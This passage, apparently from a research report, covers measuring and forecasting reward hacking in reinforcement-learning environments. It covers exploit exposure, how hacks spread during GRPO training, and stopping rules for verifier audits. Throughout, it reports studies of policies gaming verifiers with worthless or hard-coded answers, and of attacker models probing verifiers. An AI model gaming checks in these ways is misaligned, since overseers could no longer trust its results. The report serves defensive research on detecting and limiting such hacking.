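ψ = −log(−log p).

Let S(ψ) be the share of inputs with a score above ψ. Among the riskiest inputs, extreme value theory often makes the logarithm of this share approximately a straight line,

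log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to inputs too rare to appear in the test.

On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of inputs multiplies −log p for the riskiest input by the same factor. Suppose the policy's hack probability is about one in a million on the riskiest of 100 tasks and one in 10,000 on the riskiest of 1,000. In base 10, −log p falls from 6 to 4, so the factor is two thirds. Multiplying by two thirds twice more gives 2.67 and then 1.78, so the forecast hack probability is about 0.2% on the riskiest of 10,000 tasks and 1.7% on the riskiest of 100,000.

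For requests seeking dangerous chemical or biological information, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 test inputs to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 future ones. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time with 900 test inputs and 90,000 future ones. However, the average error over all forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

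Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful answer as the score, because it takes little compute to calculate. Importance sampling can provide a more realistic score that covers all harmful answers, and Angell and colleagues used it to predict the worst risk on unseen requests. Their predictions were accurate, but the unseen set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and both probably included rewordings of nearly every original request.

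Jones and colleagues assumed that the test inputs came from the same distribution as the future ones. Even if that is true, a small test set can miss a rare kind of input. Suppose one task in 2,000 uses an old verifier that is very easy to cheat. A random sample of 1,000 tasks has a 61% chance of containing none of these tasks, but an environment with 100,000 tasks would have about 50. A line fitted to the other tasks would not reflect them.

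In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. They also show that the tail can curve, which can make a forecast too high or too low even when the test set includes every kind of input.

### What each method assumes about unimagined exploits

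An importance-sampling estimate covers only the exploits that the proposal can realistically produce, and in practice assigns all others a rate of zero. EleutherAI's donor learned from examples, so someone had to know about those types of exploit beforehand. A proposal told only to cheat might find exploits that the developer had never considered, but it could still miss ones that the policy discovers by accident.

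Tail extrapolation does not require anyone to imagine the exploit on an unseen task, but it assumes that the risk there continues the pattern of the tested tasks. If the score is the probability of one known cheating solution, the forecast covers only that solution. A score based on repeated attempts can include any exploit the judge recognizes, but 100 attempts per task will usually miss exploits with a rate well below 1%.

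A developer can report these estimates alongside the upper limit from ordinary sampling, which covers every exploit the judge can recognize. Suppose importance sampling puts the combined rate of the known kinds of hack at 0.0001%, and the unchanged policy has completed 30,000 ordinary episodes without a hack. Those episodes put an upper limit of 0.01% on the total rate. In another million episodes, the developer should expect about one hack of the known kinds, but the data would be consistent with up to about 99 more hacks of kinds nobody has imagined.

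## Applying an auditor's estimate to the policy being trained

An estimate based on an auditor's attempts can be accurate for the auditor but badly wrong for the training run, because the policy behaves differently. Unlike the auditor, the policy normally tries to do the task, can't read the verifier, and changes when it earns a reward.

### The operational profile

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes a program's *operational profile* as a probability distribution over the requests it receives. If P(x) is the probability of request x, and F(x) is 1 when the program fails on x and 0 otherwise, then

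failure probability = Σ P(x)F(x).

The program determines F and its users determine P, so two people can run the same program and see different failure rates. For example, Zhao cites scores for GPT-4o of 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's questions resembled the first test and 10% resembled the second, about 87% of the answers would be correct. With the proportions reversed, about 59% would be correct.

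The same sum gives a hack rate if x is an attempt and F(x) is 1 when that attempt is a hack. The task and its verifier determine F, and the policy determines P. To measure the rate directly, a tester must generate each case with the probability it has in real use, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains. Auditors mostly look for flaws, so they deliberately favour suspicious cases. Zhao treats looking for flaws as a separate purpose of testing, which doesn't by itself measure how often failures will occur.

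### The same tasks with different searchers

Rajan's attacks on 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks show how much the results depend on the searcher. The last column counts only differences on inputs from the bug report.

| Attacker | Hackable tasks in each run | Average share | Share under the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the reference fix | 11 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the reference fix | 28, 29, 28 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
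| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 14, 18, 15 | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Suppose Sonnet 4 could never hack more than its 11 tasks, and an analyst had estimated this total exactly. The estimate would still leave out at least 17 of the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 hacked in its first run.

Because a policy in training would not see the reference fix, 32.0% is the more relevant figure for a policy as capable as Sonnet 5.5. It still isn't a hack rate, since the attacker was trying to cheat and could propose up to three patches per task.

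Models that are trying to do the task can also find different flaws from those an attacker finds. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, Rajan's attacker hacked 9 of 112 tasks. Rajan then checked 1,344 passing patches from five leading models on the public leaderboard, and a series of model reviews confirmed that 12 (0.9%) were wrong. All 1,344 patches came from the 103 tasks that remained after Rajan set aside those already repaired or excluded, so the nine hacked tasks were probably not among them. If so, the attacker had tried and failed to hack the eight tasks that the 12 wrong patches came from.

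Policies also differ from one another. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models the same tasks without telling them to cheat, and their exploit rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%. DeepSeek-V3's rate was 0.6% and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's was 13.9%, although both started from the same pretrained model. R1-Zero's later training consisted of reinforcement learning, but the models' later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Some models with rates near zero hacked more often on harder versions of the tasks.

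### Predicting which exploit a policy will use first

As described earlier, Lyu and colleagues predicted the first exploited pattern from the number of rewarded hacks expected per training step. They call this number the pattern's *exposure*:

exposure = N × p × A,

where N is the number of attempts per step, the *propensity* p is the share of the policy's attempts that use the pattern, and the acceptance rate A is the share of those that the verifier rewards.

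The policy in their experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, answered maths problems, making 256 attempts in each of 300 training steps. Another language model, the verifier, compared each answer with a reference answer and provided the only reward. The researchers tested seven verifiers. They measured acceptance by submitting an example of each of the 14 worthless answer patterns on 471 problems, and propensity by sampling 4,000 attempts from the policy before training.

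Before fine-tuning, the model used the patterns so rarely that even if a verifier had accepted every one, the total exposure would have been below 0.03 per step, about 1/70 that of any pattern that a policy later exploited first. To plant the patterns, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three starting policies so that a pattern's propensity did not depend on how readily the verifiers accepted it.

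A pattern counted as exploited when the share of answers that used it and earned an undeserved reward had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two successive evaluations. In the 12 main runs with an exploited pattern, exposure always identified the first one, while propensity alone did so in only 2. In five runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest propensity.

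Those 12 runs used only three starting policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. Six later runs are stronger evidence, because each had its own starting policy and the researchers recorded their predictions beforehand. They planted only two patterns in each run. In one run, the first pattern had a propensity of 2.13% and an acceptance rate of 61%, for an exposure of 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3. The second had a propensity of 0.59% and an acceptance rate of 90%, for an exposure of 1.4. The policy exploited the first pattern, although the verifier accepted the second at a higher rate. In all six runs, exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first.

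The prediction was wrong in one of four other runs, in which the researchers blocked a pattern by rule. The verifier accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time and the starting policy's answers in general 26% of the time, so using the pattern was hardly better than answering normally.

### Why hard problems matter

Among the main runs with planted patterns, the policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 21 runs with hard problems and in none of the 12 runs with easy problems. The original model had solved each hard problem in one or two of eight attempts, and each easy problem in five to seven.

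If the verifier accepts a share q of all attempts at a problem, a pattern's average advantage under GRPO is proportional to

(A − q) / √(q(1 − q)).

Early in training, the more vulnerable verifiers accepted about 21% of attempts on hard problems and 64% on easy ones. For a pattern accepted 61% of the time, the formula gives an average advantage of 0.98 on the hard problems and −0.06 on the easy ones. The pattern has the same exposure in both cases, but training would encourage it on the hard problems and slightly discourage it on the easy ones. Multiplying average advantage by propensity separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did.

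The formula also explains why a second exploit can replace the first. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the first pattern to take over was replaced 10, 20 or 130 steps later by another whose exposure before training had been only 0.9 to 1.5. Once a pattern with a 61% acceptance rate fills most of a group, the group average approaches 61% and that pattern gains little more, while a pattern with a 90% acceptance rate is still well above average. In all six runs in the experiment with a later takeover, the new pattern had a higher acceptance rate than the one it replaced. Lyu and colleagues therefore present exposure as a prediction of only the first exploit.

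### What the planted patterns leave untested

Planting the patterns let the researchers test whether a higher propensity causes exploitation, but it could not show how a policy first comes to use an exploit. In the three runs without planting, the policy exploited none of the patterns within 300 steps.

Worthless answers also made up an unusually large share of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, about a quarter. The share was between 3% and 3.8% in the runs with two patterns, but those runs covered only three pairs of patterns and two verifiers.

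Simple rules could recognize all 14 patterns in the policy's answers. A coding agent might carry out one exploit over dozens of actions and in many different forms, which would make the agent's propensity to use it much harder to measure. Exposure can rank only known exploits.

### Reweighting an audit

An auditor may concentrate on some tasks more than the training run will. Suppose 10% of the tasks look suspicious and receive 80% of the auditor's attempts. If the auditor hacks 30% of attempts on those tasks and 1% on the rest, its overall hack rate is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 1% = 24.2%. A policy with the same success rates that attempts all tasks equally often would have an overall rate of 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 1% = 3.9%.

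This correction is standard in testing other AI systems. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) reweights the results for each class of test case by the class's expected frequency in use. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) selects inputs that are likely to cause failures and then corrects for the uneven selection. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies several ways of doing this for models that work with code. Some use the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator, which weights each result in inverse proportion to the case's chance of selection.

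Reweighting by task still assumes that the policy uses the same exploits as the auditor on each task. To correct for this, the developer can sample attempts from the policy, measure how often it tries each exploit on the auditor's list, and multiply each frequency by that exploit's acceptance rate. The sum is the policy's hack rate through known exploits.

Unseen exploits need a modified Good-Turing estimate. Let aᵢ be the probability that the auditor successfully uses exploit *i* in an attempt, and pᵢ the corresponding probability for the policy. After n independent attempts by the auditor, the policy's average chance of using an exploit missing from the log is

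Σ pᵢ(1 − aᵢ)ⁿ.

Singletons can estimate this sum, as in the ordinary estimate. Counting each singleton as pᵢ/aᵢ instead of 1 and dividing the total by n gives an estimate whose average is Σ pᵢ(1 − aᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same sum.

An exploit that appears only once provides too little evidence to estimate its pᵢ/aᵢ, but an analyst can estimate an average ratio for a class of similar exploits. In this hypothetical example, the auditor makes 2,000 attempts and the developer samples 10,000 from the policy.

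| | Attacks on the verifier | Incomplete work that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's hacks | 300 (15%) | 20 (1%) |
| Singletons among them | 18 | 2 |
| Policy's hacks through known exploits | 3 (0.03%) | 200 (2%) |
| Policy's rate divided by auditor's rate | 0.002 | 2 |
| Estimated chance that the policy's next episode uses an unseen exploit | 0.0018% | 0.2% |

The ordinary estimate is 20/2,000, or 1%, but the reweighted estimate is about 0.2%. Nearly all of the reweighted estimate comes from the two singletons in the second column, so it is very rough. It also assumes the ratio is the same for seen and unseen exploits in a class. An exploit the auditor could never use adds nothing to the estimate, even if the policy uses it constantly.

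Nobody appears to have tested this calculation on real exploits. If the developer has the resources to check every sampled episode for any kind of hack, it is better to directly count the episodes that use exploits missing from the auditor's list. Reweighting is mainly useful when the developer can easily detect only known exploits.

### How a negligible rate can grow

Even an accurate rate for the starting policy can quickly become outdated during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that under GRPO, the probability of a rewarded answer after each round of training is a function of its probability in the round before, if the starting probability is above zero. A rewarded answer is any answer the verifier accepts, so it can be a hack.

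*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models how quickly such probabilities change. With two kinds of answer, the probability p of one kind changes at a rate proportional to

[p(1 − p)]² × (its average advantage − the other kind's average advantage).

Suppose one kind is an exploit with a constant positive difference in advantage. While p is small, it grows at a rate roughly proportional to p², so an exploit that starts ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to become common. The paper also describes a more general model, *replicator dynamics*, in which the rate is proportional to p itself. The exploit then grows exponentially at first, so starting ten times rarer only adds a fixed delay.

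The table compares the two for an exploit that would take 50 steps to reach half of all attempts from a starting rate of 1%.

| Starting rate | Steps to reach 50%, exponential growth at first | Steps to reach 50%, GRPO equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 75 | 470 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 4,600 |
| 0.0001% | 150 | 460,000 |

Both models leave out the time before the exploit first appears. An exploit with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt would first appear after about 3,900 steps on average with 256 attempts per step, or about 40 steps with the 25,000 attempts per step that Xiaomi used.

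The results from Lyu and colleagues fit the last column better because the time to exploitation was almost exactly inversely proportional to exposure. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from Prime Intellect, a company that provides tools for reinforcement learning, reports an experiment that falls between the two. Researchers trained a small model to write stories and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word, without planting anything in the model itself. Words that began in 7.81%, 1.56% and 0.31% of stories reached half of all stories after 11, 18 and 45 steps, respectively. A word that began in 0.16% of stories reached 47.7% by step 100.

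Prime Intellect concludes that training takes longer to reinforce rare hacks but still does so. But the published starting rates are all multiples of 1/640, so the rarest word in the experiment probably appeared once in 640 stories. Its true starting rate could have been from 0.004% to 0.9%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about exploits that the policy uses once in a million attempts.

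Even an exploit that never appears in an early sample can become common later in training. For four types of exploit, EleutherAI found no hacks in about 4,000 attempts at each of three early checkpoints, but the rate reached 44% by the final checkpoint. EleutherAI fine-tuned the model on examples of other exploits rather than using reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show how quickly rewards alone would raise the rate.

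Some exploits stay uncommon even with longer training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found less hacking on an easier set of coding problems. Doubling training from 400 to 800 steps made almost no difference, so the easier problems had reduced hacking rather than just delayed it.

Prime Intellect found that very easy tasks encouraged hacking, which seems to contradict this. In a separate set of writing tasks, the hidden word spread fastest when the stated task was nearly impossible, less quickly when the model already had full marks on it, and slowest when the model could gradually improve at it. The difference probably comes from how the rewards worked. Prime Intellect's hidden word earned a bonus on top of the task reward, so using it still increased the total reward when the task was easy. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments,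 an honest answer and a hack earned the same reward, so a model that could usually solve the problem had little to gain by cheating.

Hacks can also spread between problems, as in the simulator that Deng and colleagues built. In one of their environments, programs that were simply wrong but passed the visible tests were common at the start, while programs with hard-coded answers were much rarer but eventually dominated. Hacking tended to happen earlier when the model was given easy problems first or made more attempts at each problem. The researchers used the simulator to help choose four problem orderings, which delayed widespread hacking by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary orderings.

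### When to measure again

Zhao recommends stating which changes would make a reliability estimate obsolete, and separating changes in the system, its use and the way people judge failures. The equivalent for training environments can save work:

- If the verifier changes, the developer needs new acceptance rates.
- If the policy changes, the developer needs new propensities.
- If only the mix of tasks changes, reweighting the old results by task may be enough.

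A repair usually requires new acceptance rates and propensities, because the policy may switch to another exploit. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* reports that models switched when researchers blocked the exploits they had been using. When the researchers temporarily used an accurate verifier, visible hacking fell, but returned quickly once they restored the flawed one. A low hack rate during a period of accurate rewards is therefore weak evidence about what the policy will do later.

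For a policy that keeps training in an unchanged environment, exposure roughly indicates how soon to measure again. In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, the first exploited pattern took hold after about 280 steps divided by its exposure. An exposure of 2 gives about 140 steps, with a 90% range of roughly 75 to 260, so the next measurement should come before step 75. In all six later runs with two patterns, the first exploited pattern took hold within the predicted range but earlier than the central prediction.

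The number 280 applies only to that model and training set-up. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately introduced various biases into verifiers and found that the time before a policy exploited them varied substantially between biases. A developer would need a few small training runs to calibrate a measurement schedule, and should measure earlier if it increases the learning rate or the number of attempts per problem.

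The developer should also measure again as soon as one exploit becomes common. By then the group average has changed, and an exploit that ranked low at the start may be the next to spread. The new sample should come from the current policy, and a more capable policy may need a more capable auditor.

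## Deciding when to stop auditing

An audit could always continue, so a developer needs a rule for stopping. In 1980, Okumoto and Goel proposed that companies decide when to stop testing software and release it by comparing the cost of more testing with the cost of the faults it would find.

### When another hour costs more than it saves

Let c₁ be the cost of an exploit found during the audit, c₂ the cost of one found after training starts, and c₃ the cost of an hour's search. If the audit finds m(t) of a exploits in t hours on average, the expected total cost is

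c₁m(t) + c₂(a − m(t)) + c₃t.

Another hour costs c₃ and finds λ(t) exploits on average, where λ is the current discovery rate. Each find saves c₂ − c₁. The developer should therefore stop when the discovery rate falls to

λ(t) = c₃ / (c₂ − c₁).

On the Goel-Okumoto curve, the discovery rate is abe^(−bt). It reaches this threshold at

t = (1/b) × ln(ab(c₂ − c₁)/c₃),

when c₃/(b(c₂ − c₁)) exploits are expected to remain.

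For example, suppose the hypothetical audit that found 19 exploits in its first half and 7 in its second took 50 hours per half. The fitted curve has a ≈ 30 and b ≈ 0.02 per hour. If an hour costs $100 and a late exploit costs an extra $5,000, the threshold is 0.02 exploits per hour, or one every 50 hours. The developer should stop after 50 × ln 30, or about 170 hours, with one exploit expected to remain. After the first 100 hours, another 70 would cost $7,000 and find about three more exploits, saving about $15,000.

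The table shows how the answer changes with each input.

| Exploits at the start (a) | Rate per exploit per hour (b) | Extra cost of a late exploit | Stop after | Exploits expected to remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.02 | $5,000 | 170 hours | 1 |
| 15 | 0.02 | $5,000 | 135 hours | 1 |
| 60 | 0.02 | $5,000 | 205 hours | 1 |
| 30 | 0.01 | $5,000 | 271 hours | 2 |
| 30 | 0.02 | $500 | 55 hours | 10 |
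| 30 | 0.02 | $50,000 | 285 hours | 0.1 |

Doubling the number of exploits adds only 35 hours to the best stopping time, and misestimating that number adds little cost. If the environment had 60 exploits and the developer stopped after 170 hours, about two would remain. The search and the expected loss would total $27,000, compared with about $25,500 at the best stopping time.

The shape of the curve matters much more. The logarithmic curve fits the same 19 and 7 finds, but its discovery rate doesn't fall to 0.02 per hour until about 585 hours, after 20 more finds. Continuing at 100 hours is worthwhile under either curve, so the developer can postpone choosing between them. But by 170 hours, the Goel-Okumoto curve predicts three more finds and the logarithmic curve predicts six, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

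A developer could avoid choosing a curve by measuring the current discovery rate directly, but low rates take a long time to measure. After 50 hours without finding an exploit, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 0.06 per hour, three times the threshold. Showing that the rate is below the threshold would take about 150 hours without a find and cost $15,000. The developer will usually have to stop with less certainty than that.

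The extra cost of a late exploit is probably the hardest input to estimate. It might include repeating part of a training run, but an exploit that the policy never uses costs nothing. If the policy would use only one in ten of the missed exploits, and each one it uses costs an extra $5,000, the average extra cost is $500 per missed exploit, and the best stopping time falls from 170 hours to 55.

Repairs can also change when to stop, because they can add new exploits. *When to stop testing for large software systems with changing code* (Dalal and McIntosh, 1994) presents an economic framework for code that changes during testing, and describes the assumption that code stays the same as common and usually unwarranted. If each repair in the example adds 0.2 new exploits on average, each find lowers the total by only 0.8 on average, so the developer should stop after about 199 hours, with 1.25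 exploits expected to remain.

### When the total is uncertain

Okumoto and Goel's rule fixes the stopping time in advance from an estimate of *a*. In 1988, Dalal and Mallows derived a rule that uses the number of faults actually found. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) explains their method and applies it to simulated data.

Dalal and Mallows treat the total number of faults as random and suppose that each takes an exponentially distributed time to find, with a known rate μ. Let f be the cost of an hour's testing, including the cost of delaying the release, and let c be the saving from finding a fault before release. If testers have found k faults after t hours, they should stop as soon as

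(f/c) × (e^(μt) − 1)/μ ≥ k.

By time t, testers have found each fault with probability 1 − e^(−μt), so they have missed about 1/(e^(μt) − 1) faults for each one found, leaving an estimated k/(e^(μt) − 1). Under the rule, testers stop searching when this estimate falls to f/(cμ), the same threshold as in Okumoto and Goel's rule.

With the costs in the example, f/(cμ) is 1. After 100 hours and 26 finds, the estimated number of exploits left is 26/6.4, or about 4. This is above 1, so the auditor continues searching. An auditor with 20 finds would stop after 152 hours, and one with 40 would stop after 186.

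The simulated example in *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* has 1,250 bugs, and finding one before release saves a fifth of what a day of testing costs. The rule stops the test after 82 days, with 989 bugs found and an estimated 261 left. The estimate matches the true number, which is unsurprising because the simulation used the same model as the rule. According to the note, independent discovery times are unrealistic, and fixing one bug often creates others.

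The rule is also an approximation for large numbers of faults, and 30 exploits may be too few. A more serious problem is that auditors don't know μ. If μ were 0.01 per hour instead of 0.02, the 26 finds would imply about 15 remaining exploits instead of 4. Dalal and Mallows (1990) considered variants in which the distribution of discovery times is unknown. An auditor could also estimate μ from the time it takes to find planted flaws, although the estimate will be too high if the planted flaws are easier to find than real ones.

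Developers who can't estimate the harm from an exploit found late could instead set a target for the number of exploits left undiscovered. *Buying with Exact Confidence* (Dalal and Mallows, 1992) derives a stopping criterion with a guarantee for buyers of software testing. The criterion doesn't require knowing the total number of faults, though it again requires a known distribution of discovery times.

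### Stopping rules on real testing jobs

The 218 crowdtesting jobs described earlier provide a direct comparison of stopping rules. Wang and colleagues' system, iSENSE, repeatedly estimates the total number of bugs from the overlap between groups of reports. It closes a job when the bugs found reach a chosen percentage of the estimate. To avoid acting on an unstable estimate, it waits until the estimate has stayed the same for two groups in a row.

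In a separate paper on the same jobs, Wang and colleagues tested eight simpler rules. One is to close the job after a fixed number of consecutive reports with no new bug. Others are to close it when a capture-recapture estimate equals the number of bugs found. The table shows the median results for some of these rules.

| Rule for closing the job | Share of bugs found | Share of cost saved |
|---|---|---|
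| iSENSE, 80% of estimated bugs | 88.6% | 52.9% |
| iSENSE, 90% of estimated bugs | 92.3% | 44.9% |
| iSENSE, 100% of estimated bugs | 100% | 29.9% |
| Run of reports with no new bug | 91.3% | 49.4% |
| Overlap between the latest group and all earlier ones | 92.6% | 47.5% |
| Jackknife | 95.6% | 6.5% |

Stopping after a run of reports with no new bug did about as well as the more complicated methods, and Wang and colleagues judged it the best of the eight. The jackknife saved little because, in its simplest form, its estimate equals the number of bugs found only when there are no singletons (bugs reported exactly once).

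Results for individual jobs were often far from these medians. For iSENSE, the standard deviation of the share of bugs found was 16 to 17 percentage points, whichever target it used. All eight simpler rules closed some jobs too early, when the bug count had levelled off but later rose again. The percentages also count only the bugs that workers eventually reported. The savings are partly due to cautious managers deliberately letting jobs run long.

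The best run length was usually 18 to 21 reports, but the reports in these jobs came from many different people. Twenty failed searches by one AI model would provide less information if they all failed for the same reason.

An auditor whose attempts are independent can instead use the missing mass, which is the chance that the next attempt reveals a new exploit. This is the discovery rate per attempt, and Good-Turing can estimate it from the singletons. In the example, the auditor makes 20 attempts an hour, so each costs $5. Auditing is worth continuing while the estimate exceeds 5/5,000, or 0.1%. After 2,000 attempts, the auditor would stop if there were two or fewer singletons.

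Böhme points out that testers can also estimate how much more work it would take to reach a target. With f₁ singletons and f₂ exploits seen twice in n attempts, a formula from ecology puts the discovery rate after m more attempts at roughly

(f₁/n) × e^(−2f₂m/(nf₁)).

If the 2,000 attempts produced 8 singletons and 8 exploits seen twice, the current rate is 0.4%. It should fall to 0.1% after about 1,390 more attempts, or 69 hours, which agrees with the 170-hour stopping time. But the formula assumes the unseen exploits are all equally rare, so it usually predicts too fast a decline.

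### Stopping after three failed attacks

Attack-and-repair loops stop when several attacks in a row fail. Zhong and colleagues call a task *robust* after three failed attempts in one round, and show the attacker summaries of its earlier failures so it can try something else. They also call a task robust if the fixer judges three successive hacks to be legitimate solutions, so the fixer's mistakes can also end the search.

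Three failures can easily happen by chance. If the attacker succeeds in half its attempts and the repairs make no difference, the chance that all three attempts in a round fail is 12.5%, and the chance of at least one such round in ten is about 74%. The loop would label about three quarters of these tasks robust, although they were still as easy to hack as at the start. If the attacker succeeded in 30% of attempts, the share would be over 98%.

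An attacker may also fail because it can't find exploits that other attackers can. In one version of the KernelBench experiment, Zhong and colleagues gave the attacker, Gemini 3 Flash, no access to the verifier and shared no repairs between tasks. On the task they used for evaluation, the loop stopped at round 2. They then tested the repaired verifier with two stronger models that had no hints or access to the verifier.

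| Version of the loop | Outcome | Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate | Claude Opus 4.7's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repairs | – | 76% | 61% |
| No access, no shared repairs | Robust at round 2 | 20% | 61% |
| No access, shared repairs | Robust at round 5 | 0% | 6% |
| Access, no shared repairs | Robust at round 8 | 0% | 0% |
| Access and shared repairs | Still finding exploits after 14 rounds | 0% | 0% |

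The first loop to stop had not reduced Opus 4.7's success rate, while the loop that never stopped had blocked every attack by both models since round 8. The stopping point therefore depended mainly on what each loop's own attacker could find, and was a poor guide to how well the verifier resisted other attackers.

Zeng and colleagues added two conditions to their version. The loop must have accepted at least one effective repair, and no attempt on the current verifier can have earned the target reward, even if a judge later called that attempt legitimate. These conditions prevent three failures from overriding earlier evidence of a possible flaw. Zeng and colleagues still describe "robust" as an empirical stopping outcome, not a guarantee.

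On one SETA task, the loop stopped after four repairs, and Claude Opus 5 then failed to find another exploit in three attempts, even though it could see the verifier. But on the KernelBench task with five repairs, mentioned earlier, Opus 5 found another exploit after the loop had stopped.

Three failed attempts are rarely enough to justify stopping under the cost-based rule. If all success rates seemed equally likely beforehand, the attacker's expected chance of success on the next attempt is still 1/5. Stopping then makes sense only if an attempt costs at least a fifth as much as missing an exploit. The entire loop cost Zeng and colleagues an average of $1.45 per task on Terminal-Bench, so most developers could afford many more attempts.

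More attempts by the same weak attacker may not help, though. When Zeng and colleagues removed the attacker's access to the verifier, the cost fell to $0.54 per task, but Opus 5's success rate without hints was 26.8% after two rounds and still 25.8% after fifteen. When the attacker had access, the success rate fell from 18.3% to 12.1% over the same rounds.

As a compromise, Zhong and colleagues recommend letting the attacker see the verifier for the first eight rounds but not for the last two. The early rounds are meant to find difficult exploits, and the last two test the verifier against an attacker that, like the policy, cannot see it. A developer could go further by using a different and stronger model for the final test.

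### Allowing for repeated checks

Checking repeatedly and stopping at a favourable moment makes an environment look safer than it is. Suppose one attempt in ten still finds a new exploit, and the auditor stops once 18 attempts in a row have found nothing new. On average, the auditor will stop after only about 57 attempts, with a discovery rate of zero over the last 18 even though the true rate is still 10%.

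Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied when to stop testing a nuclear reactor's protection system. The electricity company wanted to show with 99% confidence that the system would fail less than once in 1,000 demands. This takes 4,602 test demands if there are no failures. If the system failed, engineers would fix the fault and test the system again, but it was unclear how long the second test should be.

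If engineers repeat the same test after each fix and ignore earlier failures, any system will eventually pass. This approach seems cautious because they also ignore all earlier successes. Littlewood and Wright instead count all the demands and failures together. The total must reach 6,635 demands after one failure, 8,402 after two and 10,041 after three. The next test therefore needs 5,635 successful demands if the first failure comes on demand 1,000, but only 2,033 if it comes on demand 4,602.

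This also qualifies the earlier advice to count only the clean episodes since the last repair, which is cautious only when the hack came late. If the first episode contains a hack and the next 100 are clean, the upper limit is about 3% if the auditor ignores the hack and 4.6% if the auditor includes it.

Littlewood and Wright's rule is Bayesian, so its 99% is the confidence someone should have after starting with all failure rates equally likely. It doesn't limit how often unacceptable systems pass. To set that limit, an auditor can use Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*. Suppose a hack rate of 0.1% is unacceptable and 0.01% is good. The auditor calculates how many times more probable the log is at the good rate than at the unacceptable one. Each clean episode multiplies this ratio by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009, and each hack divides it by 10. The environment passes when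 the ratio reaches 20. If the true rate is 0.1% or higher, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, however often the auditor checks.

The table compares the three approaches for a maximum hack rate of 0.1% and a confidence level of 95%. The last row assumes that the true rate is exactly 0.1%, the repairs do nothing, and the auditor gives up at the fourth hack.

| Hacks seen so far | Same test after each repair | Littlewood and Wright's rule | Probability ratio test |
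|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 episodes | 3,000 episodes | 3,300 episodes |
| 1 | 3,000 since the last hack | 4,700 in total | 5,900 in total |
| 2 | 3,000 since the last hack | 6,300 in total | 8,400 in total |
| 3 | 3,000 since the last hack | 7,800 in total | 11,000 in total |
| Chance of passing | 19% | 11% | At most 5% |

The probability ratio test makes a test that finds no hacks only about 10% longer, but each hack found requires about 2,600 more clean episodes. Confirming that a repair worked can therefore take a long time. Neither this test nor Littlewood and Wright's rule accounts for the possibility that a repair makes the verifier worse, so a developer who makes a major change should start a new test and report its result alongside those of earlier tests.

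### Dividing a budget among environments

A developer with many environments should not simply divide search time equally among them. Böhme criticized OSS-Fuzz in 2018 for giving more than 50 projects roughly equal time, because fuzzing stopped finding anything new in some projects after a few hours but kept producing results in others for days.

The cost-based rule also applies to dividing auditing time among several environments. If another hour in environment A would prevent more expected loss than another hour in B, the developer should move an hour from B to A. The division is therefore best when the discovery rate multiplied by the loss per exploit is the same in every environment that receives any time.

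For example, suppose three environments have 40, 10 and 2 exploits, all equally harmful, and auditors discover each exploit at a rate of 0.02 per hour. Splitting 150 hours of auditing equally leaves about 19 exploits undiscovered. The best split gives 110 hours to the first environment, 40 to the second and none to the third, and leaves about 11.

The developer doesn't know these numbers beforehand, but can start with a short search in each environment and then spend more time on those where it found the most exploits. A short search can be misleading, however. In the example, a 10-hour search of the environment with 10 exploits has about a 14% chance of finding none. The developer should therefore return occasionally to environments that seemed clean.

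Wang and colleagues suggest a similar approach for crowdtesting. For each job, their method, iSENSE, estimates the share of bugs already found and the number of reports needed to reach the next target. A manager would continue a job where the share is low and few more reports are needed, and close one where the share is high and many more are needed. In one example, a job needed 3 more reports to reach 70%, while another needed 14 to reach 90%. They illustrate the method with six jobs but don't measure how much it saves.

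Percentages can misdirect effort, because 5% of the exploits could be one exploit in a small environment and ten in a large one. Comparing expected losses is better. A verifier shared by 100 tasks deserves more attention than one used by a single task, because one exploit can affect all 100. It is better to search the shared verifier once, as a single environment, than to run 100 small searches for the same flaw.

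### Repairing, dropping or monitoring a task

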